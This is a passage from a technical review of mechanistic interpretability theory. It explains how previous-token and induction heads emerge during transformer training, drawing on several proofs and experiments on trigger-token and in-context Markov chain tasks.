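Neither key matrix learned anything until the output matrix had. The comparison between the two key matrices is less decisive. Bietti and colleagues say that $W_K^{(2)}$ is easier to learn without $W_K^{(1)}$ than $W_K^{(1)}$ is without $W_K^{(2)}$, but also that training them together seems to help, possibly because each improves the other's gradient. Once all three matrices could train, the model approached perfect accuracy.

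Recall is also a limited measure of attention because it depends only on which partner scores highest. At position 100, a score of 1 for the preceding position and 0 for the rest counts as correct recall, yet the softmax gives that position less than 3 percent of the attention. A matrix can therefore contain the right links well before the head's attention is concentrated.

Within $W_K^{(1)}$, the model learned the links for the first 64 positions much faster than those for later positions, which were still weaker after training. The factor of $1/t$ would contribute to this, but Bietti and colleagues offer another explanation. The first layer only has to mark the output after each trigger's first appearance, which usually comes early in the sequence, so most of the gradient concerns early positions.

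### Triggers, outputs and the speed of learning

When the feed-forward layer and all the predictions were included, the model learned ordinary character frequencies before it learned to use the context. Recall for $W_O^{(2)}$ also improved quickly, but accuracy after triggers rose only slightly. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the full circuit took longer to form because the key matrices learned slowly. Later in training, recall for $W_O^{(2)}$ fell slightly, perhaps because the feed-forward layer had also begun to use the induction head's output.

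Three changes to the triggers slowed the development of the circuit:

- Using fewer triggers, which leaves fewer predictions from which to learn the output links.
- Using only rare characters as fixed triggers, which has the same effect. In one comparison, the five triggers were the sixth to tenth most common characters.
- Choosing the triggers at random for each sequence, which means that $W_K^{(2)}$ must store a link for every character that could be a trigger.

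The explanations are hypotheses based on the recall measurements, and they fit the trained weights. The links in $W_K^{(2)}$ were weaker for capital letters, which are less common in the text and so were less often triggers. The links in $W_O^{(2)}$ were about equally strong for all characters, as expected when outputs are drawn uniformly.

Accuracy also depended on how the triggers' outputs were chosen in training. When each output was drawn from the usual frequencies of characters following its trigger, accuracy fell on test sequences with unusual outputs. Training with uniformly random outputs gave good accuracy on both usual and unusual outputs, probably because the feed-forward layer already predicts common outputs well, which leaves a smaller error for the circuit to learn from. Recall for $W_K^{(1)}$ was similar in both cases, however, since copying the previous token is equally useful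 whichever outputs the sequence contains.

### Relative positions remove the weakness late in the sequence

In the model of Bietti and colleagues, each position has its own vector, so the link from position 5 to 4 does nothing for the link from 105 to 104. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, repeated the three-step analysis with relative positional encoding, in which the keys contain a vector $r_{-i}$ for a token $i$ places back. The query contains only the current token. For any current token $v$, the first-layer step now gives a score for lag 1 of roughly

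$$r_{-1}^\top W_K^{(1)} e_v \approx c' \sum_{t=2}^{T} \frac{\rho_t}{t}$$

where $c' = \eta\alpha\alpha'/T$, up to factors close to 1 for most $t$ and smaller terms. The sum combines evidence from all positions into one score, which then applies everywhere in the sequence. Early triggers can thus train the head to attend to the previous token late in the sequence as well.

Wang and Sato trained both versions on sequences of 256 tokens. With absolute position vectors, the first layer failed to store most links beyond position 128, even though training covered those positions. With relative position vectors, it stored over 90 percent of the desired links. In a second experiment, they trained on sequences of 128 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 256.

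| Encoding | Accuracy up to 128 | Accuracy up to 256 | Attention score up to 128 | Attention score up to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Relative | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The first experiment is better evidence about learning because, in the second, the model never used the absolute position vectors beyond 128 during training, so it could not store links for them.

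With relative encoding, the first layer in this design links lag 1 to particular current tokens, so it may not attend to the previous token when the current token did not appear in training. Absolute position vectors avoid this problem because their links don't depend on tokens.

Wang and Sato also calculated how the finished circuit affects the logits. When attention in both layers is sharp, the logit of token $v$ after a trigger $q$ is approximately

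$$\log \pi(v \mid q) + \tau\,\frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')}$$

where $f(v)$ is the number of times $v$ has followed $q$ in the context and $\tau$ is the strength of the output links. (The formula omits a small correction for a trigger at the very first position.) If B has followed A three times and C once, the circuit adds $0.75\,\tau$ to B's logit and $0.25\,\tau$ to C's. The previous-token head makes this possible by marking every token that came after A, and the induction head averages over the marked positions.

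In a test with pairs of capitals and countries, one capital appeared in the context with two conflicting partners. The model increasingly predicted the first partner as that partner's count rose, and its predictions switched from favoring one partner to favoring the other when the counts were nearly equal. It sometimes predicted a word from its training data instead, especially when the counts were the same.

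### An order built into the proof

The theorem shows that learning from the output backwards can build the circuit, but not that ordinary training must follow this order, because the proof assumes that the matrices are trained one at a time in a sequence chosen in advance. Wang and Sato use the same sequence, so their result is not independent evidence about the order. In proofs for Markov chains where the first layer is trained first, training also produces an induction circuit.

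The gradients do offer some support for the order. If all three matrices trained together from zero in the simplified model, $W_O^{(2)}$ would initially grow in proportion to time $t$, $W_K^{(2)}$ in proportion to $t^2$ and $W_K^{(1)}$ in proportion to $t^4$. Im and colleagues found the same powers for the output, value and attention weights. The argument covers only the earliest part of training, before the matrices substantially change one another's gradients.

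The error bound also calls for a much larger vocabulary than the experiments used. In the second step, the signal is of order $1/T$ and the bound on the error is of order $T/N$, so the bound guarantees a clear signal only when $N$ is much larger than $T^2$. With sequences of 256 characters, this requires a vocabulary well above 65,000, and the experiments used 65. Bietti and colleagues call the bound crude and expect a finer analysis could improve it. For now, the evidence that the second and third steps work at realistic sizes comes from the training runs.

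They tested the first step more directly by estimating its result from limited data. Tens of thousands of tokens were enough to extract a useful signal for the output links, and extracting it became easier as the dimension increased.

The freezing experiments are only partly independent of the theory. They use finite data and many small steps, but they keep the theory's random value weights and restricted loss. They also show which parts can learn while another is missing, which may differ from the order in which the parts learn when nothing is frozen. Clamping experiments, which hold a part of the circuit in its working state, instead measure how much each missing part delays the others.

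Recall developed much as before when Bietti and colleagues trained all parameters, including the embeddings, and added layer normalization and a nonlinear feed-forward network. In a model with four heads per layer, one first-layer head did most of the previous-token attention, while several second-layer heads shared the induction behavior. With more layers, the circuit itself can vary. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) followed 12 runs of a three-layer model on in-context bigrams, where three possible induction circuits compete and the parts that grow together indicate which one the model learns.

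None of these changes to the architecture gives a previous-token head a direct use, because the task rules it out. The next character depends only on the current one, except after a trigger, when it depends on the output chosen for that sequence. The character at $t-1$ does not help predict the next one in either case if the current one is known. In the simplified model, the first layer's random value-output weights also produce vectors almost perpendicular to every output vector, so the head could hardly affect the logits directly even if that were useful for the task.

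The theorem is compatible with the result from Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, where previous-token scores rose first. In natural text, the previous token can improve predictions directly, which favors the head forming early, but the trigger task removes this direct benefit.

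## Theory with Markov chains: the previous token as the most informative position

The in-context Markov chain task requires a previous-token head for every prediction, because each sequence has its own random transition probabilities, whereas the trigger task requires one for only a few characters. In the proofs for the Markov chain task where first-layer attention is trained before second-layer attention, the gradient favors attention to the previous token (lag 1) because that token carries more information about the current token than any other earlier token does.

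### The task and two ways to solve it

A Markov chain is a table of probabilities $\pi(s' \mid s)$ that token $s'$ follows token $s$. Researchers often draw a new table for each sequence, choosing each row uniformly from all possible probability distributions.

The unigram strategy ignores order and predicts each token according to its frequency in the sequence so far. The bigram strategy looks at earlier occurrences of the current token and counts what followed them. If token $j$ has followed token $i$ on $c_{ij}$ of $N_i$ occasions and there are $k$ tokens in the vocabulary, the bigram estimate is

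$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

In the sequence A B A B B A B A, both tokens appear four times, so the unigram strategy gives each a probability of one half. The current token is A, and B followed each of the three earlier As, so the bigram strategy gives B a probability of 4/5.

An induction circuit implements the bigram strategy by averaging over all the positions it matches. The previous-token head serves only as input to the second layer here, so its value depends on how much information the previous token gives about the token at the head's own position, not about the next one.

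### How the first-layer gradient compares positions

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, analyze a two-layer model with only two trainable matrices. The first, $A^{(1)}$, sets the first layer's attention, with a separate score for every pair of positions. The second, $A^{(2)}$, scores how well the last token matches what the first layer has copied to each position. Everything else is fixed, including the output weights, so the predicted probability of a token is the total second-layer attention on its occurrences in the sequence.

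At the start of training, $A^{(1)}$ is zero, so first-layer attention is uniform, and $A^{(2)}$ is $\beta_0$ times the identity matrix, with $\beta_0$ small and positive. The second layer therefore already gives slightly more attention to positions where the first layer has copied the right token. Nichani and colleagues train $A^{(1)}$ alone and then $A^{(2)}$ alone. They also choose the last token $s_T$ uniformly at random, so that the model has to predict what follows each token equally often.

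As in the trigger task, if $s_j$ equals the last token, moving a little of position $i$'s first-layer attention to position $j$ makes the second layer attend more to position $i$ and raises the probability of the token there, $s_i$. Under cross-entropy loss, the benefit of this increase depends on the ratio of the true probability, $\pi(s_i \mid s_T)$, to the probability the model currently gives. Since second-layer attention is still almost uniform, the current probability is about $\mu(s_i)$, the token's overall frequency in that chain. Averaging over sequences and chains gives position $j$ a score of

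$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[ \sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu(s')}\, P(s_j=s,\ s_i=s') \right] - 1$$

With a vocabulary of $S$ tokens and sequences of length $T$, gradient descent subtracts the attention-weighted average from these values, as in the one-layer models, and moves the attention scores at position $i$ in proportion to $\beta_0/(ST)$ times the result. This holds up to a small error that shrinks as the sequences get longer.

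In a Markov chain, the probability that $s$ and $s'$ appear at positions $i-1$ and $i$ is $\mu(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s)$. The score of the previous position is therefore

$$g_{i,i-1} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[ \sum_{s,s'} \frac{\mu(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s)^2}{\mu(s')} \right] - 1$$

This is the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens. It is zero if they are independent and grows as they become more dependent.

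The data processing inequality explains why no earlier position does better. Every token before $i-1$ influences the token at $i$ only through the token at $i-1$, so it cannot carry more information about the token at $i$ than the token at $i-1$ does. For $j < i-1$, $g_{ij}$ is not itself a mutual information, but it is at most the average of the mutual information of $s_i$ with $s_{i-1}$ and that of $s_i$ with $s_j$, so it stays below the score of the previous position.

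Nichani and colleagues prove this result for sequences in which each token has at most one parent, an earlier token that determines its probabilities. The argument does not depend on how far back the parent is. If every token's parent were three places back, the same gradient would produce a head that attends three places back. If inputs and their labels alternate, each label's parent is the input just before it, and the inputs have no parents. A position without a parent gets almost no gradient, and its attention stays uniform.

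### A chain that stays put with probability 0.9

In a two-token chain that repeats the current token with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, the correlation between neighboring tokens is $\lambda = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, and the correlation between tokens $d$ positions apart is $\lambda^d$. Their chi-squared mutual information is $\lambda^{2d}$, and the formula for $g_{ij}$ gives a score of $\lambda^{d+1}$.

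The last column of the table gives the score when half the sequences come from this chain and half from a chain that switches with probability 0.9, for which $\lambda = -0.8$.

| Lag | Correlation | Chi-squared information | Score, repeating chain only | Score, both chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

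Among earlier positions, the previous one has the highest score in both cases. But if all sequences come from the repeating chain, the current position (lag 0) scores even higher. When a head attends to its own position, the second layer attends to copies of the current token and predicts that token again, which is right 90 percent of the time. The data processing inequality does not rule out this solution, because it only compares earlier tokens.

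Nichani and colleagues require the transition probabilities to be uniform when averaged over all chains, which rules out the current token (lag 0) as the most informative position. Under this requirement, the next token is on average no more likely to repeat the current token than to be any other token. The mixture of the two chains meets it, and its score at lag 0 is zero.

The score at lag 2 is also zero in the mixture. Tokens two places apart tend to be equal in both chains, because two switches cancel out. Copying the tokens two places after earlier occurrences of the current token therefore helps in the repeating chain and hurts equally in the switching chain. Odd lags distinguish the two chains, though less clearly as the lag grows.

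### From the first gradient step to a working circuit

Once the previous position receives the most attention, it stays ahead of the others, and its attention weight rises to at least $1 - O(1/T)$. During this stage, the second layer's preference remains as weak as at the start. The model's predictions therefore stay close to the unigram strategy while the previous-token head forms, and the loss barely changes. In the second stage, $A^{(2)}$ grows to a scale of order $\log T$, and the model begins to use what the head has copied.

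The theorem shows that the final loss exceeds the best possible value by at most a constant times $\log T / T^{c\gamma}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\gamma$ measures how far the chains are from having impossible transitions or independent tokens. The theorem assumes that sequences are long compared with the vocabulary size. The finished circuit also works on chains from outside the training distribution, as long as none of their transitions are too rare.

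Nichani and colleagues also trained larger two-layer models without fixing most of the weights in advance. For several patterns of parents, the first layer's position scores converged to the pattern in the data, and the second layer learned to match tokens. These runs support the theorem's final solution, but not its order of learning.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves a similar result with one score per lag, shared by all positions. It also trains the positional scores first, then a single number that controls how sharply the second layer attends to matches. The final loss bound has the same form. If the positional scores start out equal and the second layer already has a slight preference for matches, the comparison above applies to each lag, so the gradient is largest at lag 1. Every position contributes to the lag-1 score, much as relative encoding pooled the evidence in the trigger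 task.

That proof assumes the feed-forward network already works perfectly and omits layer normalization while the positional scores train. It covers only chains with one parent.

### When the next token depends on several earlier ones

In a second-order chain, the second layer has to match two tokens instead of one, so the first layer has to provide more information. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) studies chains with any fixed set of parents. In its model, the first layer has one head for each lag in a window, and a feed-forward network selects which of the copied tokens the second layer compares.

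Ordinary mutual information would be a poor guide to this choice. Adding irrelevant tokens to the true parents never reduces the information, but it makes exact matches rarer. For a set of lags $\mathcal S$, Chen and colleagues find that training favors the set with the highest value of

$$\tilde I(\mathcal S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( \sum_{e} \frac{\mu(e \mid Z_{\mathcal S})^2}{\mu(e)} - 1 \right) \mu(Z_{\mathcal S}) \right]$$

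where $Z_{\mathcal S}$ contains the tokens at those lags and the sum runs over possible current tokens $e$. The part in large brackets measures how much the tokens at those lags reveal about the current one. The factor $\mu(Z_{\mathcal S})$ is the probability of that combination of tokens, and it penalizes histories that seldom recur.

If all combinations of a given length are equally likely, each additional lag divides the criterion by the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, adding a second lag raises the criterion only if it makes the chi-squared information more than 10 times larger. The model may therefore use only some of the parents, or even an informative token that is not a parent. When there is only one parent, the criterion selects it, which agrees with the result of Nichani and colleagues. The criterion can select a more informative token farther back instead of the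 previous token when there are several parents.

The proof explains the choice among lags better than how a head first comes to prefer one, because each head starts with a bias toward a different lag. The head for lag 1 therefore favors the previous token before training begins. In a simulation with parents at lags 1 and 2, the first two heads came to attend fully to their assigned positions, while the third stayed close to its starting weights because the feed-forward network did not use it.

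A single head can also attend to several parents. *What One Cannot, Two Can* constructs a two-layer model with one head per layer for chains of any order. In the construction for order 3, the first-layer head gives lags 1, 2 and 3 attention in the ratio 1:3:9. Because the weights are unequal, later layers can recover which token was at which lag. The previous token gets less than 8 percent of the attention, even though the circuit depends on it. A trained model of this kind showed the same increase in attention from lag 1 to lag 3, with none beyond lag 3. A head with a low previous-token score may therefore still supply the previous token to an induction circuit.

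### A plateau at the unigram strategy

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained both layers of two-layer, attention-only transformers together. Most of their Markov chains had a vocabulary of two or three tokens, and their sequences were 100 tokens long. They compared the models' predictions with those of the two strategies throughout training.

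The models began with uniform predictions and soon came close to the unigram strategy. After a long plateau, the loss dropped again and the predictions approached the bigram strategy. By then the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second layer attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same phases, though the second drop came at different times. One-layer models never did noticeably better than the unigram strategy, even with eight times as much training.

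When each token in the chain depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer passed through unigram and bigram phases before reaching the full solution. Models with a single head did no better than the bigram strategy, although *What One Cannot, Two Can* shows that one head per layer can suffice with a feed-forward network between the layers.

#### Why the first layer has to wait

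To explain the plateau, Edelman and colleagues analyze a model without softmax. It has a weight $v_d$ for each lag $d$ and a matrix $W$ that scores the match between the current token and the tokens in the keys. For token $i$, the logit at position $p$ is

$$f_{p,i} = \sum_{r=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}[x_r=i] \sum_{d=0}^{r-1} v_d\, W_{x_p,\,x_{r-d}}$$

If only $v_1$ is nonzero and $W$ is the identity, this counts how often $i$ has followed the current token. If only $v_0$ is nonzero and every entry of $W$ is 1, it counts how often $i$ has appeared overall. The model can thus represent either strategy.

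Training starts with all lags weighted equally and all entries of $W$ equal. Because $W$ gives every pair of tokens the same score, it makes no difference which tokens the first layer copies. The weight $v_d$ affects only how much each position counts overall, so the first gradient step doesn't depend on which lag would help find matches. Its leading term is largest at lag 0, because $v_0$ applies at every position, while $v_d$ applies only from position $d+1$ onward. For a sequence of 100 tokens, this term is about 2 percent larger at lag 0 than at lag 1, and four times as large as at lag 50.

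The same step already improves $W$. In the two-token case, its diagonal entries, which match a token with itself, grow about four times as much as the others. Once $W$ distinguishes matches from mismatches, the second step affects the lags differently, and lag 1 gets the largest weight. Edelman and colleagues conclude that the second layer is learned first in this model. They find less clear evidence for the same order in full transformers.

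If $W$ changes only slightly during the first step, the simplified model combines an almost uniform $W$ with a preference for lag 0, which is nearly the unigram strategy. This may explain the plateau, but the simplified model spends much less time on it than the transformers do, possibly none, so other features of the transformer must prolong it.

#### A temporary preference for odd lags

The second step also strengthens lags 3, 5 and 7, though the task only requires looking back one token. This is the pattern in the last column of the earlier table. For chains in which both tokens have the same probability of repeating, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, $\lambda$ is uniform between −1 and 1. The average of $\lambda^{d+1}$ is then 1/3 at lag 1, 1/5 at lag 3, 1/7 at lag 5, and zero at every even lag.

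Edelman and colleagues found the same alternating pattern at the first few lags in transformers with relative position embeddings, shortly before the second drop in the loss. A general preference for nearby tokens would have given lag 2 more weight than lag 3. The pattern therefore suggests that the positional weights depended on how useful each lag was for matching, as expected from the gradient.

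#### Faster learning without useful unigrams

Edelman and colleagues varied the chains to test whether the unigram strategy is a useful first step toward the bigram strategy or holds training back. The chains ranged from ones where token frequencies gave almost all the useful information to ones where both tokens were about equally common in the long run, so the unigram strategy did no better than guessing. Transformers trained on the latter learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original distribution.

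The gradient calculation is consistent with this. When both tokens are equally common, the large first-step preference for lag 0 disappears, but $W$ still learns to match each token with itself.

The change to the data also strengthens the average dependence between neighboring tokens. In a two-token chain, the chi-squared information between neighbors is $\lambda^2$. This averages 1/6 if the two probabilities of repeating are independent and uniform, as in the original task, and 1/3 if the two are always equal, so that unigrams are useless. Removing the unigram signal therefore doubles the average signal for lag 1. At the other extreme, the two rows of the transition table are nearly equal, and the previous token reveals very little. The faster learning may come partly from the stronger dependence and not only from the absence of a distracting strategy.

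### Partial solutions where the gradient almost vanishes

Edelman and colleagues' calculation covers the first few steps for chains with two tokens. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, ask why training slows down once a model has reached a partial solution, for chains of any order and vocabularies of any size. An $n$-gram model predicts a token from the $n-1$ tokens before it, and a sub-$n$-gram solution uses only some of them. For a parameter $\theta$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

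$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\langle\, p_\theta(x) - \pi(\cdot \mid x),\ \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta} \Big\rangle$$

The first term is the model's error on a sequence $x$, and the second is how its log probabilities respond to a small change in $\theta$. Suppose that the predictions are correct on average given the last few tokens, and that this response depends only on those tokens and the chain. Then sequences that share a chain and those last tokens have the same response, and their errors cancel. The gradient is therefore zero, even though the model could predict better by using more of the context.

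In the chain that repeats with probability 0.9, for example, the unigram strategy gives A a probability of 0.5, which is 0.4 too low after A and 0.4 too high after B. Raising A's probability equally in both cases helps after A as much as it hurts after B, so only a change that treats the two cases differently would improve the predictions.

Varre and colleagues construct sub-$n$-gram solutions in a simplified two-layer transformer and show that the gradient there approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the weights get larger. They therefore call these solutions near-stationary points. When they trained a model on 4-gram data, the plateaus in its test loss matched the losses of the unigram, bigram and trigram strategies.

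At the unigram solution, if second-layer attention is uniform and does not depend on the keys, changing what the first layer copies, such as by forming a previous-token head, has no effect on the output. If first-layer attention is uniform too, the average it produces over a long sequence is almost the same at every position, so the second layer has little to match.

The result explains why training can linger at a partial solution, but it does not prove that training will reach one, or predict how long it will stay there. The result also depends on the starting weights. Varre and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues avoid staged learning by initializing each head to favor a different lag.

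### Why the proofs train the layers in different orders

In their trigger-token proof, Bietti and colleagues train first-layer attention last, after one gradient step on the output weights and one on the second layer's keys, whereas Nichani and colleagues train it first. Both orders produce a previous-token head because the two procedures start with different parts of the circuit already in place.

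| Proof | Output weights at the start | Second-layer matching at the start | Order of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Zero | Zero | Output weights, second-layer keys, first-layer attention |
| Nichani and colleagues | Fixed to copy | Weak but correct | First-layer attention, second-layer matching |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | Fixed to copy | Correct, with adjustable strength | First-layer attention, strength of matching |
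| Chen and colleagues | Fixed to copy | Weak but correct | Feed-forward network, first-layer attention, strength of matching |
| Edelman and colleagues | Fixed to copy | No preference for matches | Both layers together |

In both proofs, the gradient on first-layer attention is proportional to $\alpha\alpha'$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the output links and $\alpha'$ is the strength of the second layer's matching. Both factors start at zero in the trigger-token proof. In their proof, Nichani and colleagues fix the output link at full strength, and $\alpha'$ equals $\beta_0$. If $\beta_0$ were zero, the first stage would leave attention uniform, however long it lasted.

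The model of Edelman and colleagues falls between these cases. Its output link is in place but its matching is not, so the first layer can learn once the matching has formed. The three results agree on what a previous-token head needs before it can learn, but the models differ in how much of this is built in.

If the initial matching $\beta_0$ were negative, the second layer would attend less to matches, and the gradient would push the first layer away from the previous token. Random initial weights have no consistent tendency to match a token with its own copy, so their effects on the first layer mostly cancel. A randomly initialized model usually has to learn some of the matching before lag 1 gains a reliable advantage.

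The data also affect whether it is practical to learn matching before the previous-token head. Nichani and colleagues' proof requires sequences much longer than the vocabulary size, so that token frequencies within a sequence are reliable. The trigger-token proof instead requires a vocabulary much larger than the sequence length. With a small vocabulary and long sequences, uniform first-layer attention produces almost identical averages at every position, which makes matching hard to learn before a previous-token head exists. With a large vocabulary, a trigger that has appeared only once still leaves a recognizable trace in the averages at later positions.

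Freezing one layer while the other trains also hides how the two affect each other as they grow. Chen and colleagues give one reason to expect the same order without freezing, because in their proof the feed-forward network converges exponentially fast, first-layer attention polynomially and the strength of matching only logarithmically. They report similar results when they train everything at once. These rates apply to a model that starts with heads weighted toward different lags and a second layer weighted toward matches, so they do not show how quickly either bias would develop from random weights.

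## Theory of joint training: how the parts of an induction circuit speed each other up

In the one-layer analysis by Yüksel and colleagues, the attention and value-output weights train at the same time. When all the parts of an induction circuit train together in this way, the gradients must determine the order in which they are learned, because the proof does not impose one.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives this order for a small two-layer transformer. Each sequence contains $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then repeats one of the items. The model must output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors, new in every sequence, so the model can't memorize the pairs.

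Each item also carries a random position vector $p_i$, and its label carries $Mp_i$, where the fixed matrix $M$ swaps the two halves of the vector. The first layer can therefore learn to link each label to the item just before it, as a previous-token head would, but only for labels.

### From $28D^2$ weights to three numbers

The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. The heads have no value matrices, and each writes to its own part of the residual stream. The loss is the squared error at the last position. If the vectors have $D$ dimensions, the model has $28D^2$ weights.

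Muşat and colleagues prove that 19 numbers are enough to describe these weights throughout training. They assume that all weights start at zero, that each gradient is an average over the whole data distribution, and that this distribution stays the same if one rotates all the items, all the labels or all the position vectors together.

The average gradient then has no preferred direction. Only multiples of the identity stay the same under every rotation, so each block of weights linking one kind of content to another reduces to a single number times the identity. Blocks that link positions can also contain a multiple of $M$, because the data pair $p_i$ with $Mp_i$.

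In training, three of the 19 numbers became much larger than the rest:

- $\alpha$, in the first layer, sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it.
- $\beta$, in the second layer, sets how strongly the final item attends to positions where the first layer has copied the same item.
- $\gamma$, in the output layer, sets how strongly the model outputs what the second layer has attended to.

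Three of the 19 numbers together form an induction circuit. When Muşat and colleagues kept the other 16 at zero, these three developed in nearly the same way but slightly faster. A more standard two-layer transformer, with trainable embeddings and value-output weights, ended training with the same three links in its weights.

### The output grows first and the previous-token link last

A second theorem gives the order in which $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ emerge when only they can change. It assumes gradient flow from zero, perpendicular input vectors of unit length, and a final item that always repeats the last pair. Each number emerges when it first reaches 1/2. $\gamma$ always emerges first, after a time proportional to $N$, followed by $\beta$ and then $\alpha$, both after times proportional to $N^2$.

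As in the trigger task, the output learns first, from the average that uniform attention returns. The correct label makes up only $1/(2N+1)$ of this average, so the gradient with respect to $\gamma$ is of order $1/N$. With this average, even the best value of $\gamma$ lowers the loss only from 1 to $1 - 1/(2N+3)$.

As in the trigger task, uniform first-layer attention leaves a weak trace of each item at its label, and training then learns the matching from this trace. The trace has strength of order $1/N$, and the second layer gives the label only about $1/(2N)$ of its attention, so the gradient on $\beta$ is of order $1/N^2$.

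The gradient on $\alpha$ contains both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as factors. For large $N$, $\gamma$ is close to 1 by the time the other two have grown appreciably, and the leading terms are

$$\dot\beta \approx \frac{e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \dot\alpha \approx \frac{\beta\, e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}$$

A larger $\alpha$ strengthens the trace that trains $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ increases the gradient on $\alpha$. Dividing one equation by the other gives $\alpha \approx \beta^2/2$, so the previous-token link ($\alpha$) is weaker than the matching ($\beta$) until both reach 2, and stronger after that. The table follows this approximation for $N = 1000$.

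| Time | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Attention from the last label to its item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05% |
| $0.96\,N^2$ | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.06% |
| $1.71\,N^2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.08% |
| $2.39\,N^2$ | 2 | 2 | 0.37% |
| $2.50\,N^2$ | 3 | 4.5 | 4.3% |

Even in the last row, the loss is within 0.1 percent of its starting value. It drops soon afterwards, at about $2.51\,N^2$. The table also shows that 1/2 is a low threshold, because when $\alpha$ reaches it, the label still puts less than 0.1 percent of its attention on its item.

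Bietti and colleagues imposed this same backward order in their three-step proof, but here it follows from the gradients, provided that $\beta$ and $\gamma$ start at zero. As in the trigger task, the first layer is useful only for supplying the match.

### Why smooth growth produces a sudden drop

The simplest model of this behavior has three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose product must reach 1. With the loss $\frac12(1-abc)^2$, gradient flow gives

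$$\dot a = bc\,(1-abc)$$

and similar equations for $b$ and $c$. Each factor grows at a rate set by the product of the other two. If all three start at 0.1, they stay equal and develop as follows.

| Time | Each factor | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| 8.1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.383 |
| 9.2 | 0.80 | 0.512 | 0.119 |
| 9.8 | 0.95 | 0.857 | 0.010 |

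By time 5, every factor has doubled, but the loss has fallen by less than 2 percent. Most of the improvement comes in the last fifth of the period shown. The factors grow without jumps, but the loss depends on their product, which stays small until all three are fairly large. They also grow faster as they get larger. Starting them at 0.01 instead of 0.1 would make the wait about ten times as long.

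*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found a similar contrast between steady learning and a sudden change in language-model training. It estimated how much individual training samples contributed to induction heads. Influential samples were spread evenly over training, although the induction score rose abruptly. In the 100 steps when the heads emerged, replacing samples with influential ones from earlier or later in training helped more than replacing them with random ones. Masking 95 percent of the samples in that window did not stop the heads from developing. These results make it unlikely that a few special samples triggered the change, but they don't show which parts of the circuit were growing beforehand.

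### Three nested logits

In a transformer, the factors also pass through softmax functions, which make the change sharper. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) studied this in a classification task where items and labels alternated in the same way. Each sequence had $N = 8$ pairs, and the labels came from a fixed set of $L = 32$. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier.

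Accuracy on items from new classes first rose slowly and then jumped. During the slow phase, the network learned to guess one of the labels in the sequence, which raised the chance of a correct answer from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Previous-token attention in the first layer and attention to the correct label in the second layer appeared together at the jump, and the timing was very similar in all six runs.

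Reddy explains this with a simplified loss. Using $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for the same three roles as before, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = \log\!\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

where

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}, \qquad z' = \gamma\,\frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}, \qquad y = \beta\,\frac{e^\alpha}{e^\alpha+N}$$

The fraction in $y$ is the first-layer attention from the correct label to its item. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives that label's second-layer score, which a second softmax turns into attention. Multiplying this attention by $\gamma$ gives the logits for the final softmax. The difference between the correct label's logit and another label's is $z$ if the other label appears in the sequence and $z'$ if it doesn't.

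A change in the innermost number can therefore have a large effect once the outer ones are in place. With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 6$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 4 increases first-layer attention to the item from 11 to 87 percent and second-layer attention to the correct label from 11 to 92 percent. If $\beta$ were zero, the same change in $\alpha$ would not affect the output.

At the start, when all three numbers are zero, only $\gamma$ has a gradient:

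$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \gamma} = \frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)}$$

This is about 0.044 with 32 labels and 8 pairs. It comes entirely from learning to rule out labels that aren't in the sequence. As $\gamma$ slowly grows, the gradients on $\beta$ and then $\alpha$ increase, until both rise rapidly and the loss falls.

If every label appears in every sequence ($L = N$), the network has no absent labels to rule out, and the initial gradient is zero. Reddy tested this case in the minimal version of the network. Only two of six runs learned to use the context, and the other four settled slowly on a worse solution. In another experiment, Reddy prevented the second layer from learning a general preference for labels over items, which also develops during the slow phase. The jump still occurred, so it doesn't require that preference.

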